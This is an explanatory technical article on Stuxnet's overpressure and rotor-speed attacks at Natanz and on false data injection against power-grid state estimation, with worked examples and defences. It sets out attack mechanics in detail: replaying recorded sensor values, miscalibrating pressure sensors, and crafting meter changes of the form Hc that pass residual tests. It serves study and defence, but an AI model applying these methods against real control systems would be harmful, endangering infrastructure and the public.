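
Gas continued to flow in at stage 10. Langner reasons that it could no longer leave as product or tails because every machine at both ends was isolated, so the pressure rose in the 54 centrifuges that remained open. The valves that closed were the ones Iran had installed to contain a broken machine. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5 Disrupting Uranium Processing Natanz* explains that the software also blocked the operators' attempts to change settings during the attack, so they could not reopen the valves.

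### The relief valves

The recording, the replay, the valve closures and the pressure target are in the code. The code doesn't show which physical valve each address belonged to, and analysts disagree about this. McDonald and colleagues describe the auxiliary valves as controlling the flow of gas into or out of a stage or the whole cascade. In a reply to Symantec, Langner argues that the first fifteen were the exhaust valves that relieve overpressure. A control room screen filmed in 2010 shows gas flowing through them from the centrifuges into a separate collecting pipe.

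The Institute for Science and International Security also places most of these valves on the dump line, which supports Langner's account. If so, step 5 drained the cascade into the dump system, and each attack ended by releasing the pressure it had built up.

The exhaust valves had to stay closed until then, and false readings in the main controller were not enough to keep them closed. Each valve had its own pressure controller, which opened it without a command from the main controller. The main controller could override the pressure controllers, which was necessary when staff cleaned the plant. But the pressure controllers had displays, and a technician looking at one during the attack would have seen the pressure rising.

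Langner therefore thinks that the attackers made the sensors misreport. No pressure sensor is perfectly accurate, so a pressure controller stores corrections that convert the raw signal into the true pressure. If someone replaces these corrections with false ones, the controller can convert any signal into a normal reading, so it displays a normal value and never opens the valve. The attackers would have had to do the same to six more sensors, on the cascade's feed, product and tails pipes, because these would otherwise have stopped the feed and raised an alarm.

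The miscalibration is an inference, and the least certain part of the reconstruction. Langner introduced it in 2013 as an assumption, "with some uncertainty left"; he stated it more confidently in the 2017 edition and added the argument about the displays. McDonald and colleagues mention no miscalibration in their account of the code. The software was supposed to stop when the pressure near the feed stage had risen fivefold, so it needed at least one true reading from there. If all the pressure controllers were reporting normal values, that reading must have come from somewhere else, possibly from a second set of pressure sensors that the footage seems to show attached to individual centrifuges.

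### Why alarms and redundancy gave no help

The protection program, the software alarms and the control room screens all took their values from the same table in memory. Once Stuxnet was writing to that table, all three received values that indicated normal operation. An operator who checked the screen against the program would have found that they agreed, because both were using the same repeated 21 seconds of values. Langner considers the false values inside the controller far more important than the deception of the operators, which press coverage emphasized, because the controller makes the protective decisions.

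This corresponds to a shared portion $\beta$ of 100% in the common-cause formula for three voting channels. The first term then disappears and the second equals the PFD of a single channel, so the other two channels add no protection. Even that figure understates the risk, because the attackers chose when the readings would be false.

Iran probably also had a spare controller. Langner believes the plant used a redundant Siemens model, in which a second processor takes over if the first fails, and the code contains routines for that model. But neither processor failed, and both would have run the altered program correctly, so the mechanism that compares them would have detected no fault.

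Engineers sometimes use two different products for the same job so that the two won't share a weakness. Langner argues that such diversity improves resistance to faults exponentially but makes the attacker's work only linearly harder. The chances of independent faults multiply, while the attacker just has a second product to break into. His warning is fair for devices on the same network, but it understates the value of a second device that the attacker can't reach, such as the isolated relay that several engineers proposed after Aurora. At Natanz, a pressure gauge with its own sensor and no data link would have shown the rise in pressure to anyone who looked at it.

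Researchers have since studied how to detect replayed readings. In one approach, the controller adds a small random signal to its commands, and replayed readings can be detected because they don't show the plant's response to that signal. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018), which cites Stuxnet as its motivation, takes this approach. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) also mentions adding timestamps to the data, and applying the random signal only periodically to limit how much it disturbs the process.

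The method would have been awkward to use at Natanz because isolation valves are either open or closed, which makes it hard to add a small signal, and because the test would have had to run outside the infected controller. A simpler check for repeated data might have worked, since real pressure readings fluctuate slightly and rarely repeat a 21-second pattern exactly. Neither check would help much against an attacker who calculates new false readings that agree with one another, as researchers later showed for power grids.

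### Why the attack stopped short

Langner points out that the attackers could have destroyed far more just by leaving the valves closed, because the gas would eventually have solidified and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller. Iran's engineers would then have investigated and, in Langner's view, found the cause fairly easily. Instead, the software monitored the pressure closely, ended the attack when the pressure reached a limit, and waited weeks before trying again. Langner concludes that the purpose was to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack. Centrifuge failures were already normal at the plant, so a few more would have looked like the usual trouble.

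Destroying many centrifuges at once might not have achieved much. In the summer of 2010 Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner estimates that destroying all the working machines at once would have delayed Iran by no more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet as a whole.

*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, with most of that money spent on this first version. Langner assumes that the developers needed a working test cascade filled with real uranium gas, because the same manipulations have quite different effects on empty centrifuges.

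The Institute for Science and International Security agrees that the limited scale could have kept the operators from getting suspicious, but it expected more immediate damage. It estimates that the normal gas pressure at the rotor wall is 20 to 30 torr, or about 27 to 40 millibar. Five times that is 133 to 200 millibar. By the institute's figures, the gas turns solid at about 173 millibar at 27 °C. The solidified gas can unbalance the spinning rotor or make it too heavy to hold together.

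The institute calculated that an attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges per cascade, or 18%, if the feed stage survived. It was less sure than Langner that isolating the end stages would trap the gas. If the gas could still get out, the danger would come mainly from a surge just after the valves closed. The isolated machines might also be damaged, because the gas inside them would keep circulating and heating up.

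The fivefold target therefore reached the range in which rotors could fail immediately. Langner's description of "great care to avoid catastrophic damage" thus seems too strong if it means that the attackers wanted no machines to break during the attack. But the pressure limit, the time limit and the release of gas at the end would make little sense if they had wanted to destroy as many machines as possible. Nobody outside Iran and the attackers' circle knows how well the attack worked. McDonald and colleagues take the later switch to manipulating rotor speeds as a sign that the first version had not fully met the attackers' goals.

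### Dependence on the plant's layout

Version 0.5 could act only on a plant that matched its description of Natanz. It expected up to 18 cascades, each with 15 stages of particular sizes and no more than 164 centrifuges, and labels in a particular format. It repeated the whole check whenever engineers loaded a new program into the controller. Langner considers the attack so over-engineered that a small oversight by its developers, or a change in the plant, would have made it ineffective. At worst, the controller's program would have crashed and alerted the staff. The developers evidently worried about this, because the code contains an unusual number of tests for errors and abandons the attack if it detects an error.

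Iran eventually changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the attack useless. But by Langner's account it kept the old layout until 2012, about three years after version 0.5 had stopped spreading. Changing the layout as a precaution would have been a major job because welded pipes connected the stages. Renaming the valves and sensors in the engineering software might have been enough to stop the malware from recognising the plant, but nobody at Natanz had a reason to do so.

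Only the part of the attack that did the physical harm had to be tailored so closely to Natanz. The attackers had to know how many machines to isolate in each stage, how high the pressure could go and which sensors would raise an alarm. Recording and replaying the readings required much less knowledge. According to *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, an attacker can do that without knowing the system or its control logic in detail.

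## Stuxnet's second version: rotor speeds and the evidence of damage

In 2009 the attackers switched to a version of Stuxnet that changed how fast the centrifuges at Natanz spun and left the valves and pressure sensors alone. Security companies discovered this version in 2010 and worked out in detail what its code was supposed to do. It is much less clear how many centrifuges it broke, or whether Iran lost any enriched uranium as a result.

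### The speed attack

A motor at the bottom of each centrifuge turned the rotor. The motor's speed depended on a frequency converter, a power supply that a controller can set to a chosen frequency. According to Langner, one controller ran all 164 drives of a cascade.

Symantec reconstructed the attack's timetable from the code. The software first monitored the drives for about 13 days to check that they were running in the expected range. For fifteen minutes, it then commanded a speed of 84,600 revolutions per minute (rpm) instead of the usual 63,000, before letting the plant return to normal. About 27 days later, it commanded the rotors to slow to 120 rpm and return to normal speed, with fifty minutes allotted for the whole sequence. After another 27 days, it started again with the high speed.

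Spinning a rotor too fast stretches its wall. The stress in the wall of a thin spinning tube is $\sigma = \rho v^2$, where $\rho$ is the density of the metal and $v$ is the speed of the wall, so raising the speed by a third raises the stress by about 80%. Albright and colleagues calculate that the wall would have moved at 443 metres per second at the highest speed Stuxnet commanded. The IR-1's aluminium rotor can withstand wall speeds of 440 to 450 metres per second.

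Slowing a rotor down is dangerous because of resonance. No rotor is perfectly balanced, so its centre of mass lies slightly off the axis and pulls it sideways on every turn. A long tube also has natural frequencies at which it bends to and fro. When it turns at one of these frequencies, called a critical speed, each pull adds to the bend that the last one left. In the simplest textbook model, which has a single critical speed, the rotor bends by

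$$A = \frac{e\,r^2}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)^2+(2\zeta r)^2}}$$

Here $e$ is the distance from the axis to the centre of mass, $r$ is the speed divided by the critical speed, and $\zeta$ measures the damping. If $\zeta$ were 0.01, for example, a rotor held at its critical speed would bend by 50 times $e$. Far above that speed, the bend shrinks to about $e$ and the rotor runs smoothly.

The IR-1 normally runs above some of its critical speeds, so it passes through them whenever it starts or stops. Langner notes that it can break each time. Passing through quickly is safer because the vibration takes time to build up. A complete slowdown and restart would have taken every centrifuge in the cascade through these speeds twice.

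The rotors may never have reached the speeds the software commanded. Albright and colleagues think fifteen minutes may have been too short to reach the maximum, although the speeds reached could still have been destructive. During the slowdown, they say, the frequency may have dropped by less than 200 hertz before the attack ended. In that case the rotors would still have been turning at more than 50,000 rpm and would have passed through fewer critical speeds, possibly none. Langner doubts that the first speed increase wrecked most of the centrifuges, because the attackers had planned a different attack on the same cascade for a month later.

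### Frozen displays and working protection

Only Stuxnet's overpressure attack replayed recorded readings. The method wouldn't have worked on the smaller controllers that ran the drives. Many accounts say that Stuxnet also recorded normal rotor speeds and played them back to the operators, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about the malware.

In the speed attack, the software suspended the controller's normal program, which read the speeds from the converters and stored them in memory for monitoring software to read. The stored values stopped updating, so a display would have kept showing the speeds from just before the attack. Rotors normally run at a constant speed, so an unchanging number would not have surprised anyone.

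Stuxnet's second version was poorly disguised. Langner thinks experienced engineers would eventually have noticed that the control program stopped for up to an hour, though they would have needed some reason to look. If the rotors slowed down as ordered, anyone in the hall without ear protection could have heard the change.

The software did not touch the cascade protection system, which ran on separate controllers, so the isolation and exhaust valves still worked. If a whole stage was lost, the system could empty the cascade. But according to Albright and colleagues, each attack switched off the converters' own warning and safety functions, which would have alerted operators to a change in speed.

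In the reliability calculation, this attack raised the number of demands on the protection system without changing its probability of failure on demand. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored Natanz, said that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a year. For a cascade of 164, that is at most about one every three weeks. The attack strained all 164 within the same 15 minutes, and could do this to several cascades at once. The protection system could keep one broken machine from damaging its neighbours, but it could not stop the drives from breaking them all.

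Langner takes the working protection system as evidence that the attackers did not want a catastrophe. They already had code for interfering with that system, and a small piece of it could have disabled the protection during a speed attack. He thinks they again aimed to wear the rotors out, and also to make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), an exchange of letters, the political scientist Jon Lindsay attributes the restraint to the attackers' fear of being caught by the Iranians. Langner thinks this fear had faded by 2009, because the new version was much easier to notice.

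The code is good evidence that the attackers settled for limited damage, but weaker evidence that they preferred it. This version's copy of the overpressure attack was unfinished and disabled, so they may have had no working code for the protection system at the time. The speed they ordered was also close to the rotor's breaking point, which is odd if they only meant to wear the machines out.

### Discovery

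VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported the malware on 17 June 2010. In August, Symantec announced that the malware could change the programs on industrial controllers and hide the changes. By November, researchers knew that it looked for frequency converters from two manufacturers, Vacon of Finland and Fararo Paya of Iran, running at 807 to 1,210 hertz. Schneier explained in *Stuxnet News* that the United States restricts exports of converters that run above 600 hertz because enrichment plants can use them.

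The first version had attracted no such attention, because the project files that carried it looked ordinary, or at worst pirated. The new version copied itself between Windows computers, whether or not they had the Siemens engineering software. It exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, and it carried stolen digital certificates so that Windows would accept it as legitimate. Langner suggests that the attackers had lost direct access to the computers of people who worked at the plant, so the software had to reach the plant by spreading on its own. Even antivirus researchers who knew nothing about centrifuges could see that software this elaborate deserved investigation.

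They then found the disabled overpressure routine in the same package. Langner thinks the first version might otherwise never have come to light.

By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through, and the 12,000 infections that Symantec could trace led back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers had infected these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010, and apparently relied on contractors to carry the software into the plant at Natanz. These records point to a different route from the one in a popular story, in which a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz on an engineer's laptop. Langner also rejects that story, because an infected controller held only the attack program, without the part that spreads.

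### Who was responsible

Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The main public evidence is David Sanger's reporting in the *New York Times*, especially his article of 1 June 2012. Langner guesses that five to ten senior officials had talked to Sanger about the operation, reportedly called Olympic Games. Lindsay cites reports that the George W. Bush administration authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. *The Pleasures of Self-Deception* (Jones, 2011) reports that early in 2011 officials of both countries declined to confirm the story, though the Israelis reportedly "grinned widely" when asked.

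The code is consistent with this attribution but does not prove it. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew which converters it used, and Albright and colleagues found that even the IAEA did not know which ones the plant used.

### How many centrifuges broke

IAEA inspectors who visited Natanz in January 2010 noticed centrifuges failing at an unprecedented rate, according to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, a book extract. The inspectors did not know the cause, and apparently neither did the Iranian technicians.

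Albright and colleagues estimated the losses from the IAEA's quarterly reports, which recorded how many cascades were enriching uranium, under vacuum without gas, or merely installed. The trouble was greatest in module A26, which had 18 cascades. Twelve of them were enriching in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By the report of February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18, or 1,804 centrifuges. Disconnected centrifuges aren't necessarily broken, and Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000, equivalent to six cascades, out of a peak of 8,692.

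*Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reports a similar number from the IAEA's surveillance cameras. Over six months, Iranian workers removed more than 10% of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges, and hundreds of new ones arrived to replace them.

The removals are fairly well established, but the link to Stuxnet is inferred from their timing and from the match between the code and the IR-1. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had converters from the two manufacturers, and according to Symantec, the software did nothing unless it found at least 33 such converters. The neighbouring module A24 showed no obvious widespread damage, perhaps because it used other equipment or because Iran replaced its broken machines faster. The centrifuges in A26 may have been badly made, though that wouldn't explain why they took so long to fail.

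The early part of the decline is especially hard to attribute to the second version. The first infection Symantec traced, at an outside organisation, dates from 23 June 2009, and two cascades in A26 had stopped enriching by August. To cause that, the software would have had to reach the plant and complete 13 days of monitoring within weeks. The first version may still have been active, or these stoppages may have been unrelated to Stuxnet.

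Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts of the damage. President Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that enemy software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", while Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran the country's nuclear programme, said that Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm. In December 2010 Langner expected that Stuxnet had already damaged many more than 984 centrifuges. By 2013 he was more cautious, pointing out that there was no information on how many controllers it had infected, and that the problems in the 2009 reports could in theory have had a completely different cause. *Stuxnet, revisited (again)* (Aanonsen, 2025) still refers to "major damage".

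### The effect on enrichment

Jones used the same IAEA reports to calculate how much low-enriched uranium Natanz produced.

| Period | Cascades enriching | Kilograms per month |
|---|---|---|
| February to May 2009 | 30 at the end | 53 |
| August to October 2009 | 24 at the end | 57 |
| Late November 2009 to early August 2010 | Mostly 23 or 24 | 78 to 81 |
| August to October 2010 | 29 at the end | 91 |

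Although a fifth of the cascades were out of action, Iran's production of enriched uranium rose by about 45% around the beginning of 2010 because each remaining centrifuge produced about 75% more than before. Press reports had combined the news of Stuxnet with official statements that Iran was three to five years from a bomb. Jones replies that even if production had fallen in proportion to the number of working cascades, Iran would have lost only about four months.

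These figures don't show how much Iran would have produced with all its centrifuges. If 30 cascades had been running from late November 2009 to early August 2010, each as productive as those that were, production would have been about 100 kilograms a month instead of 80. The total shortfall comes to a little over two months' production. This rough estimate ignores any additional cascades that Iran might have started in the meantime.

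Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, finds the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. Barzashka allows that production might have grown faster without the attack but sees no setback, in passages quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* Barzashka argues that if Iran wanted a bomb, Stuxnet was a net benefit, because Iran became more careful about protecting its plants while the rest of the world believed the programme was in trouble. Production data can't test that claim, which depends on how governments would otherwise have behaved. A 2013 study by Lindsay, quoted in Glaser's *Cyberwar on Iran Won’t Work. Here’s Why* (2017), concluded that Stuxnet caused a temporary slow-down in enrichment at best.

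Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a February 2011 draft report by the institute behind the estimate of 1,000 centrifuges. The report concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Iran had enough spare machines to recover. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *What Cyber Attack?*, it was feeding gas to 31 cascades by 20 February 2011, one more than in May 2009.

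During the recovery, between February and August 2010, Iran used proportionally more uranium gas to get the same output, so the centrifuges may have been working less efficiently. In mid-November Iran briefly stopped enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raised Stuxnet as a possible cause, but the malware had been public for five months by then, and Iran may have stopped the plant to clear it from the computers.

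## False data injection: how altered meter readings pass the error check

An independent pressure gauge at Natanz would have exposed the false readings by showing a different pressure. Power grid operators routinely compare readings from hundreds of meters in this way and discard those that don't fit. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved that an attacker can get past this comparison by altering several readings together in the right proportions, which researchers call false data injection.

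### Why operators estimate the state of the grid

Grid operators need to know how much power each line is carrying and whether the grid would survive the loss of a line or a generator. They can work out both from the state of the grid, which is the size and phase angle of the voltage at every bus. A bus is a junction where lines, generators and consumers connect. The phase angle is how far one voltage runs ahead of another, the quantity that mattered in the Aurora test.

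Meters can often measure the size of a voltage directly, but its angle is harder to measure. Bi and Zhang (2016), in *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid*, explain that control centres usually calculate the angles from power measurements. Phasor measurement units can measure angles directly, but they are expensive to install, so most grids measure some angles and calculate the rest.

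State estimation calculates the condition of the whole power network from many imperfect meter readings. Control room staff use the result to plan for breakdowns, for instance by raising the output of one generator in case another fails. If the estimate is wrong, they may prepare for the wrong problem.

The exact equations are nonlinear, so engineers sometimes replace them with a linear approximation called the DC model. (It describes alternating current all the same.) The model treats the voltage at every bus as having its normal size, and the power on a line is then proportional to the difference in angle between the two ends. All the readings together obey

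$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ meter readings, $x$ is the list of $n$ unknown angles, and $e$ is the list of meter errors. The matrix $H$ has a row for each meter and a column for each angle, and its entries depend on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. One bus is the reference, with its angle set to zero, so a grid with 300 buses has 299 unknown angles.

In principle $n$ well-placed meters are enough to find $n$ angles. Grids have more than that, and the $m-n$ surplus readings make it possible to check for errors. Because the readings never agree perfectly, the control centre picks the angles that fit them best:

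$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz$$

This weighted least-squares estimate minimises the weighted sum of the squared differences between the readings and the values calculated from the angles. The matrix $W$ gives each meter a weight of $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of its error, so more accurate meters count for more.

### The two usual tests

The residual, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, is what remains after the fit, with one entry for each meter. Bad-data detection checks for residuals too large to be ordinary measurement noise.

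The chi-square test adds them all up:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the meters have only small, normally distributed errors, $J$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom. Operators choose an acceptable false alarm rate, say 5%, and look up the value that $J$ would exceed that often. They treat a larger $J$ as a sign of bad data. Nobody checks for an unusually small $J$ because, as *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) explains, bad data are expected to increase the residual.

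Control centres use the largest normalized residual test to find a faulty reading. The test divides each meter's residual by the standard deviation it would have if all the meters were sound, then compares the largest result with a threshold. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) gives the usual threshold as three standard deviations. If the largest result exceeds the threshold, the control centre removes that reading, estimates the state again and repeats the test until the remaining readings pass.

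Both tests come from work on faulty equipment done in the 1970s or earlier. Kim, Tong and Thomas write in *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (2013) that the tests were originally meant to filter out meters that were broken or had the wrong settings. Engineers realised that several bad readings could interact and make a sound meter look like the worst one, and they developed more elaborate methods for identifying the bad readings. But according to Liu and colleagues, all these methods still relied on the size of the residual to decide whether there was any bad data.

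### One faulty meter

A network of three buses is enough to show how the check works and how it fails. A line with a meter connects each pair of buses. The true flows are 0.1 from bus 1 to bus 2, 0.2 from bus 1 to bus 3, and 0.1 from bus 2 to bus 3. If one unit is 100 megawatts, these are 10, 20 and 10 megawatts.

Let $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the angles by which buses 2 and 3 lag behind bus 1, and let all three lines have the same electrical properties, scaled so that the flow equals the difference in angle. Then

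$$\begin{pmatrix}P_{12}\\P_{13}\\P_{23}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_2\\x_3\end{pmatrix}$$

The true angles are $x_2 = 0.1$ and $x_3 = 0.2$. There are three readings and two unknowns, which leaves one check:

$$P_{12}-P_{13}+P_{23}=0$$

The angle differences around a closed loop must add up to zero, just as the climbs and descents do on a walk that ends where it started. The true flows satisfy this law, since $0.1-0.2+0.1=0$.

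If the first meter breaks and reads 0.4, the sum around the loop is 0.3 instead of zero. Least squares weights the three meters equally, so it spreads the discrepancy evenly over them.

| Flow | True value | Reading | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_{12}$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| $P_{13}$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| $P_{23}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

If each meter is normally accurate to about $\sigma = 0.02$, then $J = 3 \times 0.1^2/0.02^2 = 75$. The threshold for a 5% false alarm rate with one degree of freedom is 3.84, so the test detects the fault easily. It would detect any discrepancy around the loop larger than about 0.07.

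However, it cannot identify the broken meter, because all three normalized residuals have the same size, 8.7. The residuals would have been the same if, instead, the second meter had read −0.1 or the third had read 0.4. As Sou, Sandberg and Johansson (2012) describe in *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks*, when losing two particular meters would leave the state undetermined, the tests can detect an error in one of them but cannot identify which one. Any two of the three meters here form such a pair.

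A fourth meter would make it possible to identify the wrong reading. Suppose it measures the total power leaving bus 1 and reads 0.3. Dropping the reading of 0.4 is then the only way to leave three readings that agree.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks*, point out that the consistency conditions between line flows come from the network's loops. In a network with no loops and only one flow meter on each line, there would be nothing to check. Without the line from bus 2 to bus 3, any pair of readings for the other two lines would be possible, and one false reading would pass unnoticed.

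### The theorem

An attacker adds a list of changes $a$ to the readings, so that the control centre receives $z + a$. Liu and colleagues proved that if the original readings pass the test, the altered ones also pass whenever

$$a = Hc$$

for some list $c$ of changes to the angles. In other words, the attacker picks a false state and changes every reading by exactly the amount by which it would have changed if the grid had really moved to that state.

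The proof takes two lines. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z+Hc) = \hat{x} + (H^TWH)^{-1}(H^TWH)\,c = \hat{x}+c$$

and the new residual is

$$r_a = (z+Hc) - H(\hat{x}+c) = z - H\hat{x} = r$$

The estimate shifts by exactly $c$, which the attacker can make as large as they like, while every meter's residual stays the same. The chi-square test and the largest normalized residual test both rely on these residuals, so neither can detect the attack. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because it would reject the altered readings only when it would also have rejected the unaltered ones.

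Liu, Ning and Reiter's longer journal version (2011) also shows, in effect, that a change to the readings must have the form $Hc$ for the least-squares fit to absorb it completely and leave the calculated errors unchanged. Attackers can deviate slightly from this form, since the test will usually accept a small extra inconsistency as noise. In the three-bus grid, that would allow a single altered meter to be wrong by a few hundredths.

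The formula for $a$ doesn't contain $z$, so the attacker can calculate $a$ without knowing the current meter readings. Unlike the recording replayed at Natanz, the altered readings keep their natural fluctuations and are only shifted by a chosen amount. But the attacker needs a model of the grid to calculate the shift.

### Two altered meters

In the three-bus grid, suppose the attacker wants the control centre to estimate that bus 2 lags by 0.4 instead of 0.1. The change in the angles is $c = (0.3,\ 0)$, and multiplying by $H$ gives $a = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.3)$. The first meter now reads 0.4, as it did when it was broken. The second still reads 0.2, and the third reads −0.2 instead of 0.1.

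The sum around the loop is $0.4-0.2-0.2=0$, so all three residuals are zero. The second wrong reading removed the alarm that the first one produced.

In reality, bus 2 consumes nothing and passes its power on to bus 3, where customers use 0.3. The false estimate shows customers at bus 2 using 0.6 and those at bus 3 using nothing. The line between buses 1 and 2 appears to carry four times its actual load, and power between buses 2 and 3 appears to flow backward. Staff might reduce the load on the first line even though it has plenty of spare capacity. They would catch the deception if they knew that the generator at bus 1 was producing only 0.3, since the false flows require 0.6.

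A meter for that output, like the fourth meter above, would help only if the attacker could not reach it. Otherwise the attacker would have to change three readings instead of two, but the altered readings could still agree.

Accidental faults rarely agree this way, but an attacker who can write to two of the meters can make them agree every time. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three meters is faulty 1% of the time, independently of the others, with an error anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Two will be faulty at once about three times in 10,000. In roughly 13% of those cases the two errors cancel closely enough to pass the test, so the overall chance is about one in 25,000. In a large grid with many more checks, a substantial error would have to pass more of them at once.

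An attacker can also benefit from setting off the alarm. If only the first meter is altered, to read 0.4, the operators know that one reading is bad but not which one. If they discard the third, the remaining two are consistent with each other, and the estimate becomes $x_2 = 0.4$ and $x_3 = 0.2$. This is the same false state as before, produced by altering one meter instead of two. Kim and colleagues developed this into what they call a data framing attack, in which the attacker deliberately triggers the alarm so that the control centre discards correct readings. They found conditions under which this attack needs only half as many meters as one that avoids the alarm.

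### Which meters to protect

Operators might make some meters tamper-proof, for example with guards or secure communications. Protecting one meter in the three-bus grid is not enough, because whichever one they choose, the attacker can alter the other two so that all three readings agree.

| Protected | False readings that still agree ($P_{12}$, $P_{13}$, $P_{23}$) |
|---|---|
| $P_{12}$ | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
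| $P_{13}$ | 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 |
| $P_{23}$ | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$ | None |

With $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$ protected, the attacker can change only the third reading. But the first two readings determine both angles, so the third flow must be 0.1. Any substantial change to the third reading breaks the loop law and sets off the alarm.

The same reasoning holds for a grid of any size. Let $H_P$ be the rows of $H$ that belong to the protected meters. The attacker must leave those readings alone, so the false change in the angles has to satisfy

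$$H_P\,c = 0$$

If the protected meters determine every angle by themselves, the only solution is $c = 0$, and there is no attack. Otherwise, some nonzero $c$ satisfies the equation, and the attacker can use it. In *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) showed that protecting a basic set of measurements, meaning a smallest set from which one can calculate the whole state, is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. They also considered verifying some of the angles independently, which leaves fewer for the protected meters to determine.

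The rule makes protection expensive because it can require securing several hundred measurements. A basic set contains one meter for each unknown angle, so a grid with $N$ buses needs $N-1$ protected measurements no matter how many meters it has, as *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) notes.

The protected meters also have to be the right ones. If the operators protect only flow meters, the lines with those meters must connect all the buses without forming a loop, as the lines from bus 1 to buses 2 and 3 do. Suppose the grid also had a bus 4, connected only to bus 3. There would then be three unknown angles, but protecting the three meters around the original loop would leave bus 4 exposed, because none of their readings depends on its angle.

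An operator who can't afford the full set can still protect part of the grid. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, proved that a group of angles is safe from undetectable changes if and only if the protected meters determine those angles. For instance, protecting $P_{12}$ alone secures the angle at bus 2, so the attacker can falsify only the angle at bus 3. Protecting $P_{23}$ alone secures neither angle, since that meter measures only the difference between them. Bi and Zhang suggest starting with the most important substations. Securing meters in a random order could leave much of the grid open to attack during a long installation programme.

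Kim and colleagues state that an undetectable attack exists if and only if removing the attacked meters would leave the grid's state undetermined. Liu and colleagues show that an attack always exists if the attacker controls more than $m-n$ meters. An attacker who controls $k$ meters has to leave the other $m-k$ readings unchanged, which imposes $m-k$ equations on the $n$ entries of $c$. When $k$ is greater than $m-n$, there are fewer equations than unknowns. In the three-bus grid $m-n$ is 1, so any two meters are enough. In a large grid, far fewer than $m-n$ meters may be enough, because each angle affects only the meters near its own bus.

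### What the theorem assumes

The proof depends on the linear model. In the full nonlinear equations, the effect of a change in angle depends on the current state of the grid, so $H$ is accurate only near one operating point. Changes calculated from an inaccurate $H$ leave a residual, which the tests may detect if the changes are large. This makes the attack harder to calculate, but the tests still can't guarantee detection. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes the readings that obey the laws of physics as a curved surface. The residual measures the distance from that surface, so an attacker who moves the readings along the surface can still leave the residual unchanged.

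The attacker must also know $H$, which depends on which lines are in service and so changes with maintenance and breakdowns. Normally only the control centre has the current version. Liu and colleagues warned in 2009 against assuming that attackers could never obtain it, since maps and satellite photographs show much of the network. Xiao and Weng argue that someone with enough past readings could infer the necessary relationships without having $H$.

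Finally, the attacker needs write access to the right meters, or to their readings before the control centre uses them. Many of the meters are in protected substations, and the attacker has to alter all the chosen readings consistently. In 2009 Liu and colleagues warned that these attacks could have catastrophic effects such as large blackouts. But in the 2011 version of their paper, they concluded that real-world constraints strictly limit such attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

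## False data injection in practice: tests, limits and defences

The theorem shows that altered readings can pass the error check, but it assumes a linear model of the grid and an attacker who knows that model. Researchers have also got altered readings past the check on larger simulated networks, on commercial control software and in tests using the more accurate nonlinear equations. It is much less clear that doing so would damage a grid.

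### How many meters an attacker needs

Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test networks with 9 to 300 buses. The largest has 1,122 meters, but an attacker who didn't need to cause a particular error could avoid detection by altering only four of them. Four were also enough in each of the smaller networks, because most buses connect to only a few neighbours. If a single line joins a bus to the grid, a change in that bus's angle affects four readings: the flow at each end of the line and the power entering or leaving the grid at each of the two buses. An ordinary PC found a suitable set of four meters in about a tenth of a second.

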